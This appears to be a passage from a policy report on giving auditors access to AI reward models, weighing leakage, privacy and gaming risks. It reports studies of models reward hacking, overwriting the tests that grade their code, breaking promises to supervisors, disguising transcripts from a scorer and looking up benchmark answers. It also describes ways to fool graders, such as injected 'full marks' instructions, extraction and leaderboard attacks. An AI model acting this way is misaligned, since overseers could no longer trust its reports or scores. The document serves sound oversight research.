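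A model can also show behaviours that its reward signal never encouraged. The model in the auditing game showed five, and an auditor who approved the signal would have missed them.

There is some evidence that problems in a reward model carry over to the policies trained with it. Zang and colleagues chose five reward models that had done well in their audit and five that had done badly. They used each to train two policies from the same version of Llama 3 8B, one on clean prompts and the other on altered ones. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers, with instructions to ignore style. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the more often the policy trained on altered prompts lost, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Selecting only good and bad performers probably made the relationship look stronger than it would across a typical range of reward models. The experiment also measured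 how altered prompts affected general quality, not flattery. For flattery, the best evidence is still the best-of-n experiment by Shapira and colleagues, in which the policy's behaviour moved in the direction the reward model favoured.

A reward model audit can't replace tests of the finished model. But OpenAI and Apollo both report that models' awareness of being tested has affected the results of such tests, and a conventional reward model probably doesn't have this problem.

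### Which questions need the reward model

To find out whether a product flatters its users, an auditor should test the product. The auditor may not need the reward model even to find out whether training made the flattery worse. In the ideal case, training raises the log-odds of flattery (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of correction) by β times the score gap. In the quiz example, with β at 2 and a score gap of 1.0, flattery rose from 30% to 76%, which raised its log-odds by 2.0, from −0.85 to 1.15. An auditor who can see the probabilities from before and after training can therefore infer what the training rewarded without seeing the reward model.

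Christian and colleagues used the same relationship to treat the difference between two language models as an implicit reward model. To test this, they trained a version of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and their method recovered those words better than the other methods they tried. They had to give less weight to very unlikely words, which otherwise dominated the results. The method measures only the combined effect of everything that changed between the two models.

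| Audit question | Access that best answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the product flatter users? | The finished model |
| Did training increase the flattery? | Models from before and after training, preferably with probabilities |
| Which grader rewarded it? | Every grader, and the rules that combine their scores |
| Why does that grader favour it? | Preference data, instructions to labellers and the grader's base model |
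| Did a grader receive something it shouldn't have? | Training records, then tests of the grader |
| Could the same grader cause trouble in the next model? | The grader, and the next starting model |

The case for access is clearest when an auditor needs to know which grader caused a problem, because a finished model blends the effects of all its graders. OpenAI's staff could trace the goblins to one personality signal, and the GPT-4o problem partly to users' ratings, because they could examine each signal separately. An outsider with only the finished models could have documented both problems thoroughly and still recommended the wrong fix.

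An auditor with access to the reward model can also detect a fault before it appears. The training in the earlier example raises the flattery rate of a starting model from 1% to only 7%, which a company might reasonably accept. If the company then uses the same reward model to train a new starting model that flatters 30% of the time, the rate reaches 76%. Tests of the first product would have given little warning of this, but an auditor could have measured the reward model's score gap of 1.0 before the second was trained.

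## How much capability would leak through a reward model

An auditor who can use a reward model to predict a fault has learned something a competitor might also want to know. Capability could leak in three ways: someone could steal the reward model's weights, build a working copy from its scores, or remember a useful detail after the audit. Personal data about the people who supplied the preferences could also leak, which would hurt those people much more than it helped a rival.

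### Bulk data and short secrets

In his argument for assessing training runs, Meinke of Apollo Research calls information "diffuse" if it is valuable only in bulk, and "concentrated" if a few sentences can convey it. A reward model's weights are diffuse. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If a company let one megabyte of results leave its secure machine each day, a visitor would need 383 years to carry the weights out, or 96 years after compressing them to 4 bits each.

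Stolen weights would still be the worst of these leaks, because someone who stole a reward model built on an unreleased base model would also have most of that base model. They could presumably make it generate text again by training a new output layer. If a company uses its policy as the judge, as DeepSeek does for harder tasks, the thief would have the company's product.

A rubric can reveal a lot in very little data. Ten criteria and their weights might fill two kilobytes, which would pass through almost any limit on outgoing data. Meinke's examples of such compact secrets include the sources of reinforcement learning data and the model's architecture. He expects deeper inspections to expose more of them, because an assessor can't make sense of a model's recorded attempts at tasks without knowing the training objective, some of the settings and how the developer handles bad attempts.

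The flattery test needs none of that context except β, the setting that determines how strongly training follows the scores. The auditor needs β to predict how often the trained policy will flatter users. But β is a single number, so an auditor who learned it could not unlearn it. The auditor could avoid learning it by publishing predictions for several values and letting the company work out privately which one applies.

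### What a hundred thousand scores contain

An auditor who uses a research interface never handles the weights, and the leak looks trivial when measured in bytes. A hundred thousand 16-bit scores come to 200 kilobytes, about one part in 700,000 of the 140-gigabyte weight file. Collecting them would take 20 days at a limit of 5,000 scores a day.

The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a rival doesn't need to rebuild the file. It already has a language model that can recognise a compliment or a mistake in an answer. It lacks only the company's preferences, which may take up very little space.

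The clearest case is a reward model whose last layer is the only secret. Suppose the score depends on just two features, agreement with the user and factual accuracy, and anyone can calculate both for any answer. Then

score = a × agreement + b × accuracy + c

and a rival needs to find three numbers. If an answer with neither feature scores 0.5, c is 0.5. If an answer with full agreement and no accuracy scores 2.0, a is 1.5. If an accurate answer with no agreement scores 1.0, b is 0.5. After three scores, the rival can predict every other score exactly.

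The same algebra works for any number of features. A linear scoring layer that uses d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, so about d + 1 exact scores will determine it, provided none of the scores can be calculated from the others. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 represents text with 8,192 features. If a company trained only a scoring layer on top of that public model, 8,193 exact scores would reveal the layer. Those scores would fill 16 kilobytes and take less than two days to collect.

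This probably doesn't describe the leading companies' reward models. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers trained the rest of the network along with the scoring layer, which changes the features. The leading companies also presumably build on base models that outsiders don't have. The exact method is a danger for a smaller company that adds a scoring layer to an open model and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

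Against the others, a rival would have to train a substitute on labelled examples, and would get only an approximate copy. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 preference pairs to substantially reduce inherited biases, which gives a rough idea of how many examples a rival would need. Scoring nine answers to one prompt gives 36 pairs, so a rival could get 100,000 pairs from 25,000 scores in five days. However, pairs that share answers overlap heavily, so they would teach the substitute less than 100,000 independent pairs would.

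Nobody appears to have published an attempt to copy a company's private reward model this way, so it's unclear how good the copy would be. Inside OpenAI, a written rubric matched about 76% of one reward model's choices, which suggests that a fair amount of that model's judgement could fit on a page or so.

### Rounding, rankings and limits

Companies can make copying harder by returning less information. The table shows the most information that a test of 50,000 answer pairs could reveal under four arrangements, assuming scores run from −10 to 10.

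| What the company returns | Most it can reveal | What the flattery test loses |
|---|---|---|
| A 16-bit score for each answer | 200 kilobytes | Nothing |
| Each score rounded to the nearest tenth | 96 kilobytes | Each gap may be off by up to 0.1 |
| Which answer in each pair scored higher | 6 kilobytes | The size of every gap |
| The average gap for each 1,000 pairs | 100 bytes | Every individual result |

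Rounding barely affects the audit. A true gap of 1.0 might appear as anything from 0.9 to 1.1, so the predicted preference for flattery would lie between 71% and 75%. Rounding also prevents exact algebraic solutions, because each score now gives a narrow range instead of a number. But a rival can narrow those ranges with more queries, and rounding would hardly hinder someone training an approximate substitute.

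*Securing AI Systems* (2025) recommends a stricter defence: returning only a result, without the underlying score. For a reward model, this would mean reporting only which of two answers scored higher. Each comparison would then reveal at most one bit. To determine 8,192 numbers to 8 bits each, a rival would need at least 65,536 comparisons, which would take 13 days at 5,000 a day. With exact scores, it would take less than two days.

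Releasing only rankings would probably hurt the auditor more than the rival. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged, so a copy made from rankings can't recover the original scale. The rival can easily compensate by adjusting β in its own training, and ordinary reward models learn from rankings anyway. But the auditor has no way to replace the missing information about the gaps between scores.

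Giving auditors only average scores protects the company best. Averages suit an auditor who already has a fixed test, but they would hide the few flattering answers with extremely high scores that can dominate training.

A daily query limit doesn't separate auditors from copiers very well. At 5,000 scores a day, an auditor could collect 210,000 in six weeks, far more than the 25,000 a copier would need for 100,000 pairs.

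How much capability leaks depends more on what the queries cover than on how many there are. The 25,600 scores in the flattery test described earlier would form more than 1.6 million pairs, but all of them would be about users' factual mistakes. A rival couldn't use them to train a good reward model for code or poetry. A company could therefore allow many queries on an agreed subject and far fewer outside it. If the test is secret, approved code inside an enclave could check that the questions are on that subject without showing them to the company.

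### What copying experiments have found

Researchers have studied model extraction, building a working copy of a model from its answers to queries, for about a decade. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that a moderate number of queries was enough to copy linear models, decision trees and small neural networks very accurately. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the weights of commercial language models, a serious result but far short of a working copy.

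More recent work targets information that companies deliberately hide. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) shows that outsiders can recover the hidden reasoning of proprietary models, which is more effective than final answers for training a copy. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) tries to use a finished model's answers to infer the safety reward it was trained on, although many different rewards could explain the same answers. Keeping a reward model private can make a rival's estimate less precise, but it can't prevent this kind of inference.

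In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful measurements for a research interface. They studied services that return scores, such as a classifier's confidence in each possible label. Training a copy takes far fewer examples with full scores than with labels alone, because the scores also show how close the other labels came. Their defence adds random noise to the scores. Across more than thirty combinations of model and dataset, they could choose how much the noise reduced accuracy, with an average error of 0.6 to 1.4% when they calibrated each model separately. Copies trained on the noisy scores generally got worse as the service's accuracy fell.

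An attacker can try to remove the noise by sending the same input repeatedly and averaging the results. If the noise is fresh each time, this works slowly. Suppose a company adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to a reward model's scores. Reducing that to 0.05 takes 100 queries per answer, so doing this for 25,000 answers would take 2.5 million queries, or 500 days at the usual limit. If the noise is always the same for a given input, averaging repeated queries doesn't reduce it.

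Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this proves little. Someone copying a model doesn't have to remove the noise from each score, because training on many different inputs averages some of it out. They say nobody has established the minimum number of queries needed to copy a whole model. They tested image classifiers and language models choosing among fixed options, so their results apply to reward models only by analogy.

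The flattery test would still work well with noisy scores, because the auditor needs only one average. In the same example, the noise in a single score gap has a standard deviation of 0.71, but averaging over 1,000 pairs reduces it to about 0.02. The copier, however, has to learn thousands of numbers from equally noisy data.

The noise would make a search for the highest-scoring answers unreliable, though. Among 1,000 answers, the largest boost from noise would be about 1.6 points, which is more than the gap between flattery and correction in the quiz example. An auditor might therefore report an answer as the worst failure only because noise raised its score. The company should tell the auditor how much noise it has added and offer exact scores for a small number of answers that the auditor wants to check.

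### Whether scores reveal the preference data

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It relies on overfitting, because a model often does slightly better on examples it was trained on. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa et al., 2024) applied this attack to preference data, looking for both single answers and whole comparisons (the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one).

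Feng and colleagues compared direct preference optimisation (DPO) with the classic method of training against a reward model. In tests on two real datasets, the DPO models were more vulnerable. They explain that under the classic method the policy never trains directly on the preference data, so it has less opportunity to memorise it.

They tested finished policies, not reward models, but their explanation should worry anyone planning to open a reward model. Like a DPO policy, a reward model trains directly on the comparisons, so it may reveal more about them than the chatbot does. If it scored one pair of answers unusually far apart and a reworded version of the same pair much closer together, an attacker might suspect that it had memorised the original. Attacks of this sort on the huge datasets used in pretraining mostly do little better than guessing, but preference datasets are far smaller,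 which probably makes them easier targets.

The harm from queries alone would usually be modest, because the attacker must already have the text. Someone who had a copy of a private message could perhaps confirm that its author had typed it into a chatbot and that the company had trained on it. They could not discover messages they had never seen this way, or learn which worker had judged a message. An auditor who reads the preference data directly would see much more, so removing names and user messages from those records matters more than restricting scores. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change what is published, could reduce the remaining risk.

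### The Mercor breach

The largest recent scare over this kind of data involved Mercor, a supplier that recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed a security breach in spring 2026.

Much less is certain about what the attackers took. Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected when hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The gang published samples that appeared to contain Slack messages, internal tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Record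 reported that the gang claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes, and Mercor did not immediately answer the outlet's questions about the claim.

The claims most relevant to reward models are the least certain. Nolan says that reports of the breach exposing customers' datasets and details of their secret projects are unconfirmed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) cites Wired's reporting that the hackers may have obtained the methods behind leading models. According to Benzinga, OpenAI said that the breach did not affect its users' data but that it was checking whether its proprietary datasets had leaked. OpenAI kept its projects with Mercor running. In a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a Meta spokesman confirmed that Meta had paused its work with Mercor.

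If the gang's figure is right, the stolen data would be about 20 million times larger than 100,000 reward model scores. Meta presumably cared less about the data's size than about whether it included short secrets, such as instructions to experts or criteria for judging their work. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that nobody outside knows how much of the data concerned training methods and how much concerned the experts themselves. The sellers allegedly wanted $1 million for a non-exclusive copy. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so a buyer could have recovered the price with less than a day's worth of usable work.

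The contractors have the clearest complaint. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions over exposed data that included biometrics and screenshots of people's computers. Mercor disputes the claims. The contractors may have lost control of information they can't change, such as their faces, whatever a rival gained.

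The breach weakens one argument for secrecy, because AI companies already share sensitive training material with outside firms that employ large numbers of contractors. Admitting a few vetted researchers would add little to the risk. The breach also shows that an audit should avoid creating another copy of the data that criminals could steal. Researchers can avoid this by working on the company's machines, though they might still disclose what they learn.

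AI companies have evidently decided that such suppliers are worth the risk. By July, Mercor was seeking a valuation of $20 billion, double the previous October's, and still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor had also bought Deeptune, an AI training startup.

### What a rival would gain

A rival that copied a reward model would save some of the cost of collecting preferences, but might not get a better product. Malik and colleagues found a mismatch between model families, so the copy might need retraining before it was much use. The rival could instead use a public chatbot as a judge.

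A rival's gain also depends on how much better private reward models are than open ones, which no public test measures. The audit by Zang and colleagues found many faults in open models, especially in general conversation. If private models no longer have those faults, a rival would gain most from a copy that judged conversation well. Otherwise, the copy would have the same faults.

Rivals now seem to want tasks, training environments and verifiers more than labels, based on the shift in demand described in Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on companies that sell training data. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository, where a model attempts tasks and a grader checks the results. People in the industry told Huxiu that a single record of a user's behaviour can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a complete record of someone doing a job for about 10,000.

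At those prices, an auditor who saw 20 behaviour records would see data worth 20,000 to 60,000 yuan, or several thousand dollars. A developer buying 10,000 records would pay 10 to 30 million yuan. The data's value is diffuse in Meinke's sense, because a company can show an auditor enough examples to explain a fault without giving away much of the collection.

Environments can improve a model considerably. In September 2026, Mercor published a guide describing how its specialists wrote 1,928 tasks for further training of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* describes the guide and summarises evidence that American suppliers sell to Chinese developers. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year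 with American data-labelling firms, which covers much more than environments. ChinaTalk said data it reviewed indicated that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

Citing Forbes, Kulikova (2026) reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's chief executive has confirmed the company has Chinese clients, but says they bring in less than 1% of its revenue and denies helping anyone copy American models. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor also plans an Asian office to win more business in the region, including from Chinese model developers.

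A rival that can buy tasks and graders openly has less reason to infiltrate a research programme to collect 5,000 scores a day. The evidence above does not show, however, that suppliers resell one customer's private graders to another.

A leak could still hurt a company by revealing how it makes good environments, which are hard to make. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released for its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through Git logs, the record of past changes to the code. A model could presumably earn the reward by reading the logs instead of doing the work. A company's method for preventing such shortcuts is a valuable secret, and it may be short enough to explain in a paragraph.

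As companies rely more on rubrics and environments, the value therefore shifts towards secrets that query limits can't protect. For the flattery test, a company can hide most of these secrets by giving the auditor scores from the graders that judge conversation and withholding the coding environments. An auditor investigating whether training rewarded cheating would need those environments, so the company would have to rely more on confidentiality agreements, older training runs and careful choice of the people it admits.

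## Whether access would make gaming easier

A confidentiality agreement can stop a researcher from passing secrets to a rival, but published findings can reach anyone, including the next model in training. Companies may therefore worry that audits would make it easier for the model in training, outsiders who write text for a grader to judge, or the developer under audit to earn undeserved high scores. Each has different opportunities to game the scores, so a precaution against one may not stop the others.

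### Training on text about graders

The text used to train language models includes AI research. Suppose an auditor reports that a company's reward model gives higher scores to answers that open with a compliment. If the report ends up in the next model's training data, that model might open with compliments because it has learned that graders reward them.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on documents about reward hacking can cause it to reward hack. They generated two sets of documents, one about a fictional world where Claude exploits flaws in its reward whenever it can, and one about a world where it never does. The documents discussed cheating but contained no examples of it. They trained several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that encouraged cheating, such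 as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications.

The largest model cheated in 4.7% of responses before this training, 9.1% after training on the documents in which Claude cheats, and 3.5% after training on the others. For a version of Claude Haiku, the corresponding rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. Not every model followed this pattern. Haiku also became more likely to match its answers to a user's politics after training on documents about cheating, and less likely after training on documents showing the opposite. This is the closest result to the flattery test.

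Realistic further training undid much of this. Haiku was then almost never deceptive and no longer overwrote the tests that graded its code, though the subtler effects sometimes persisted in weaker form. The researchers had also used an unrealistic amount of text about cheating, 149.9 million tokens, which is roughly 5,000 times the length of a long audit report.

In a less reassuring extra experiment, the researchers took models that rarely reasoned about reward and trained them on tasks where cheating earned reward. All of them cheated more, but the ones that had earlier been trained on text about cheating reasoned about reward much more often. Training on such text may therefore leave a tendency that later training can bring out.

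The formula for the trained policy suggests that a small effect from published audit reports could grow considerably during training. In the earlier example, a model that flattered 1% of the time before training did so 7% of the time afterwards. If published reports raised the starting rate to 5%, the same training would raise it to 28%. No experiment has measured such an effect from a real audit report.

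Some evidence suggests that ordinary research papers influence models. In November 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported signs that earlier alignment papers had affected their models' behaviour in some tests, according to a passage quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025). The model in Anthropic's auditing game exploited reward model errors that it had encountered only in written descriptions. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the experiment by Hu and colleagues to argue that publishing descriptions of AI risks may make those risks more likely.

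### What models already guess

The usual reply to the concern that access would make gaming easier is that models work out what graders reward without anyone publishing it. The best evidence comes from a paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), which defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that aims to satisfy the grader and a model that aims to help the developer behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

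To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. For one copy, the documents might say that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other copy reads the reverse. Then

grader gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate of single quotes when the leadership prefers them

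A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap. The two preferences must conflict because, in earlier trials where the documents described only one party's preference, models often assumed that everyone else shared it. Each copy read about 20 million tokens. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, not how AI models behaved.

The team applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed much less.

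The researchers also tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a task it could finish only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
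| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. A published finding that the grader rewarded finished tasks would therefore have changed little, even though the model seems responsive to news about its grader. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty did change its behaviour, and for the better. Some of that improvement may have come from reading so much about honesty, since both sets of documents made the early version keep its promise more often.

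Training a model to cheat also made it more responsive to the grader. Redwood Research supplied versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 that had learned to alter the tests used to check their code. On one feature of coding style, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

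The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and the increase was uneven across tests. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in another model might only mean that the model hadn't learned what the documents said.

Other work shows models guessing about graders unprompted. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the share of o3's responses to alignment tests that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the same kind of training, although none of that training used alignment tasks. The model also increasingly searched its surroundings for a grader that it assumed was there. Its guesses could be wrong, and it sometimes considered many different ideas about what would earn a reward.

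Models do use published information when they find it, though. In METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed to be driven mainly by wanting to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents had read the benchmark's paper and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, so they worked hard to disguise their transcripts.

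The reply is therefore convincing for familiar faults but weaker for obscure ones. Many public documents already describe how reward models can favour flattery, so another report would add almost nothing. A model would be much less likely to infer that mentioning goblins earned a higher score. If an auditor finds a quirk like that, the company should fix the reward model before anyone publishes the details.

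### Strangers who write for the grader

Reward models are easy to fool with text written to score highly, as researchers have shown with public ones. Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses. Because they follow instructions, they can also be fooled by an answer that tells them to give it full marks.

A reward model's flaws are useful only to someone whose text the model will score, and outsiders can rarely submit answers to a private one. Even if a company uses the model to choose among answers in its live product, users write only the prompts, so they might influence the choice but can't submit their own answers.

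Training data suppliers could use details of a reward model to game it. Suppose a company pays a supplier for every example answer that its reward model scores above 2.0. If the supplier learns that a confident tone adds 0.5, it can raise an answer's score from 1.6 to 2.1 without checking any facts. The company would then pay for worse data and train its next model on it. Companies that filter data this way have a good reason to keep the details from their suppliers, but they could still share them with a vetted researcher.

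The risk is also greater when the grader is the same model the company sells, as it is for DeepSeek's harder tasks. A sentence that inflates scores during training might also inflate them when a customer uses the model to rank job applications. An auditor who finds such a sentence should treat it like a software vulnerability, describing the weakness publicly but withholding the exact words until the company has fixed it.

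### A cleaner reward model for the auditor

The developer has the best opportunity to cheat, because it decides which model the auditor tests. It could supply a reward model that rewards flattery less than the one that trained its chatbot. This could also happen by accident, since a large company may have dozens of versions and staff could easily load the wrong one. Attestation wouldn't catch the substitution, because it shows only which model is running during the audit.

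A replay check could help. If the supplied model is the one used in training, it should give the same scores to the same answers. The check would have four steps:

1. During training, the company records each prompt, the policy's answer, exactly what each grader received, its version and its score.
2. At regular intervals, the company gives an outside party a fingerprint of the new records, so that it can't rewrite them later without anyone noticing.
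3. At the audit, the auditor chooses records at random and checks them against the fingerprints.
4. The supplied model scores those answers again, and the auditor compares the results.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of this check on a company's reward model, so its value can only be judged by reasoning. A modest sample would catch a crude substitution. If the supplied model gave clearly different scores on 1% of the records, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300).

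A careful substitution is harder to catch. Suppose the replacement differs only when a user is mistaken, and one record in 1,000 involves a mistaken user. A sample of 300 records would miss the difference about 74% of the time. The auditor would need to search the records for mistaken users and test those conversations separately, which would mean seeing more of what users and labellers wrote.

The auditor's scores also won't always match the recorded ones exactly. Different chips can produce slightly different numbers, and a language model judging by a rubric might give an answer 7 out of 10 on one run and 8 on the next. With such a judge, the auditor should score each answer several times and check whether the recorded score is a plausible result. Many training systems rescale scores or combine those from several graders before using them. If a raw score of 2.0 became 0.8 in the records,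 the auditor couldn't check it without the company's formula.

A more basic limit is that the records contain only answers the policy wrote. If the starting model almost never flattered anyone, there will be few flattering answers to replay. The check would then reveal little about how the reward model scores flattery, which an auditor would want to know before the company used that reward model to train a more flattering model. A company could also train a replacement reward model that reproduces the recorded scores but scores other answers differently.

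The company could also falsify the records as it made them, by saving scores from a clean model while it trained on scores from another. Fingerprints can prove that nobody changed the records later, but not that the records were true to begin with. The policy's behaviour is a partial check. In the quiz example, training raised flattery from 30% to 76%. If the supplied model scored correction 0.5 higher than flattery, the formula predicts that flattery would instead have fallen to about 14%. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, but a contradiction that large would need explaining.

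The company could provide stronger evidence by repeating a short stretch of training under supervision. It would start from one saved version, use the recorded scores, and check whether the result was close to the next saved version. This would be expensive, and small numerical differences would make an exact match unlikely.

The replay check is probably better at finding mistakes than at defeating a conspiracy. It is still useful, because OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally exposed models' reasoning to their graders, and records of what each grader received would have shown those mistakes directly.

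### How a hidden test wears out

A developer can also supply the right reward model but tune it first to pass the auditor's test. Hiding the questions stops the developer from training on them, but if the auditor keeps reusing the test, the developer can gradually learn something about it from the scores alone.

Repeated testing can inflate a company's score through luck alone. Suppose a company has 20 versions of a reward model, each of which truly prefers correction on 70% of prompts. On a hidden test of 500 questions, the best of the 20 would typically score about 74% by chance. If the company keeps that version, its reported score will be about four points too high. The error can grow much faster if the company uses each result to design the next version.

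In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to show how using a hidden test to choose variables can inflate the score on that test. They created 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for the hidden test, and gave each one of two labels at random, so no method could truly predict more than 50% of the labels. They then picked out the variables that happened to match the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them. The combination appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the hidden test but was no better than guessing on new data.

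The proposed remedy, the reusable holdout, limits what the analyst learns about the hidden data. The analyst measures a result on the training data, and the system privately compares it with the result on the hidden data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that the result holds up. If they are far apart, the analyst gets the hidden result with random noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the hidden data must be replaced. The system can answer a very large number of questions as long as few of them expose a discrepancy.

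An auditor could adapt this to the flattery test. The company would report, for example, that its reward model preferred correction on 95% of its own questions. If the permitted difference were four points and the figure on the auditor's hidden questions were 93%, the auditor would only confirm the company's claim. If the hidden figure were 70%, the company would receive a close approximation of it and lose part of its budget. The company would learn that it had a problem, but very little about which questions had revealed it.

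*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies the same problem in machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores. It describes a simple attack on a test with yes-or-no answers that lets a team climb the leaderboard without learning anything about the subject. The team submits many random answer sheets, keeps the ones that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. Each of those sheets is slightly better than chance on the hidden questions, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

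For a test with n questions and k submissions, this attack can inflate the score by an amount that grows like √(k/n). If the team chose all its submissions before seeing any scores, the largest error would grow only like √(ln(k)/n). The table compares the two for a test of 10,000 questions, leaving out constant factors.

| Versions tested (k) | All chosen in advance, √(ln k/n) | Chosen to exploit earlier scores, √(k/n) |
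|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

After 1,000 versions, the error could therefore be about 3 percentage points in one case and about 30 in the other. Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. This hides the small differences that the attack relies on. No method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(ln k/n), and the Ladder's guarantee is weaker, at about 0.12 in the last row of the table. But in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, the Ladder came close to the ideal.

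The Ladder protects a test less well against a company with several accounts, perhaps held through a subsidiary or a contractor. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed for the same accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. An auditor would need roughly ten times as many questions for a company with ten accounts, so it is easier to make sure that each company has only one.

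In practice, reused tests have lost reliability more slowly than the theory says they could. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a competition and found little sign of overfitting to the test. Researchers have also built new versions of two image tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after years of heavy reuse. Models scored 3 to 15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% lower on the new ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes this largely to differences between the old and new images. The people using the original tests weren't trying to defeat them, though, and a company whose product launch depends on an audit might be.

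The danger depends mostly on how often the company gets a score. If an auditor reports four times a year, the attack could use a year's results to distort a 10,000-question test by only about two points. If the auditor leaves the test in an enclave and lets the company run it on every new version, the company could collect 1,000 scores in a few months. Auditors should therefore control when the test runs, and report a pass or a rounded figure instead of an exact score.

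### What secrecy costs

Every precaution against gaming also makes an audit harder for other researchers to check. A delay before publication is the easiest to justify, because the company needs time to fix its reward model. But other companies' reward models may have the same flaw, and those companies won't know to look for it until the report is published, so the delay should have a fixed end. A delay also doesn't keep the report out of later training data, though by then the company would no longer be using the reward model it describes.

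Withholding the test questions protects a test that the auditor plans to use again, but it prevents readers from judging whether the questions were fair. They couldn't tell, for instance, whether the auditor had mistaken novelists for confused users. The auditor could publish a random tenth of the questions and stop using them. With 1,000 questions and a true rate of 70%, removing 100 would raise the standard error only from 1.4 to 1.5 percentage points, and readers would have 100 examples to examine. The auditor could also show the full set to another accredited auditor.

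Keeping reports out of training data interferes with science the least, because people can still read them. Auditors can put a distinctive string of characters in a report so that developers can filter the report out. This works only if developers cooperate, and news stories and summaries usually won't include the string. A model with internet access can also find a report that was never in its training data. NIST reports that Scale AI, a company that tests models, found some of them looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

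For the flattery test, an auditor could immediately publish the method, the overall result and a sample of the questions. The case for withholding is strongest for the remaining questions and for any exact phrase that reliably earns a high score from a grader still in use.

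## What clinical trial data sharing shows about vetted access to company secrets

Drug companies have faced a similar dispute. Outsiders needed the companies' detailed trial records to check whether drugs were safe, but the companies worried about commercial secrets, patients' privacy and incompetent analysis. Since 2013, many have shared the records with vetted researchers. Their experience applies to reward models only by analogy, but it covers thousands of requests, a few of which led to serious disputes.

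Outsiders had good reason to ask for trial data. Research cited in *The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project* (Ross, 2024) suggests that about half of clinical trials are never published, and that in 62% of those that are, the researchers changed, introduced or omitted at least one main outcome.

### From proposal to publication

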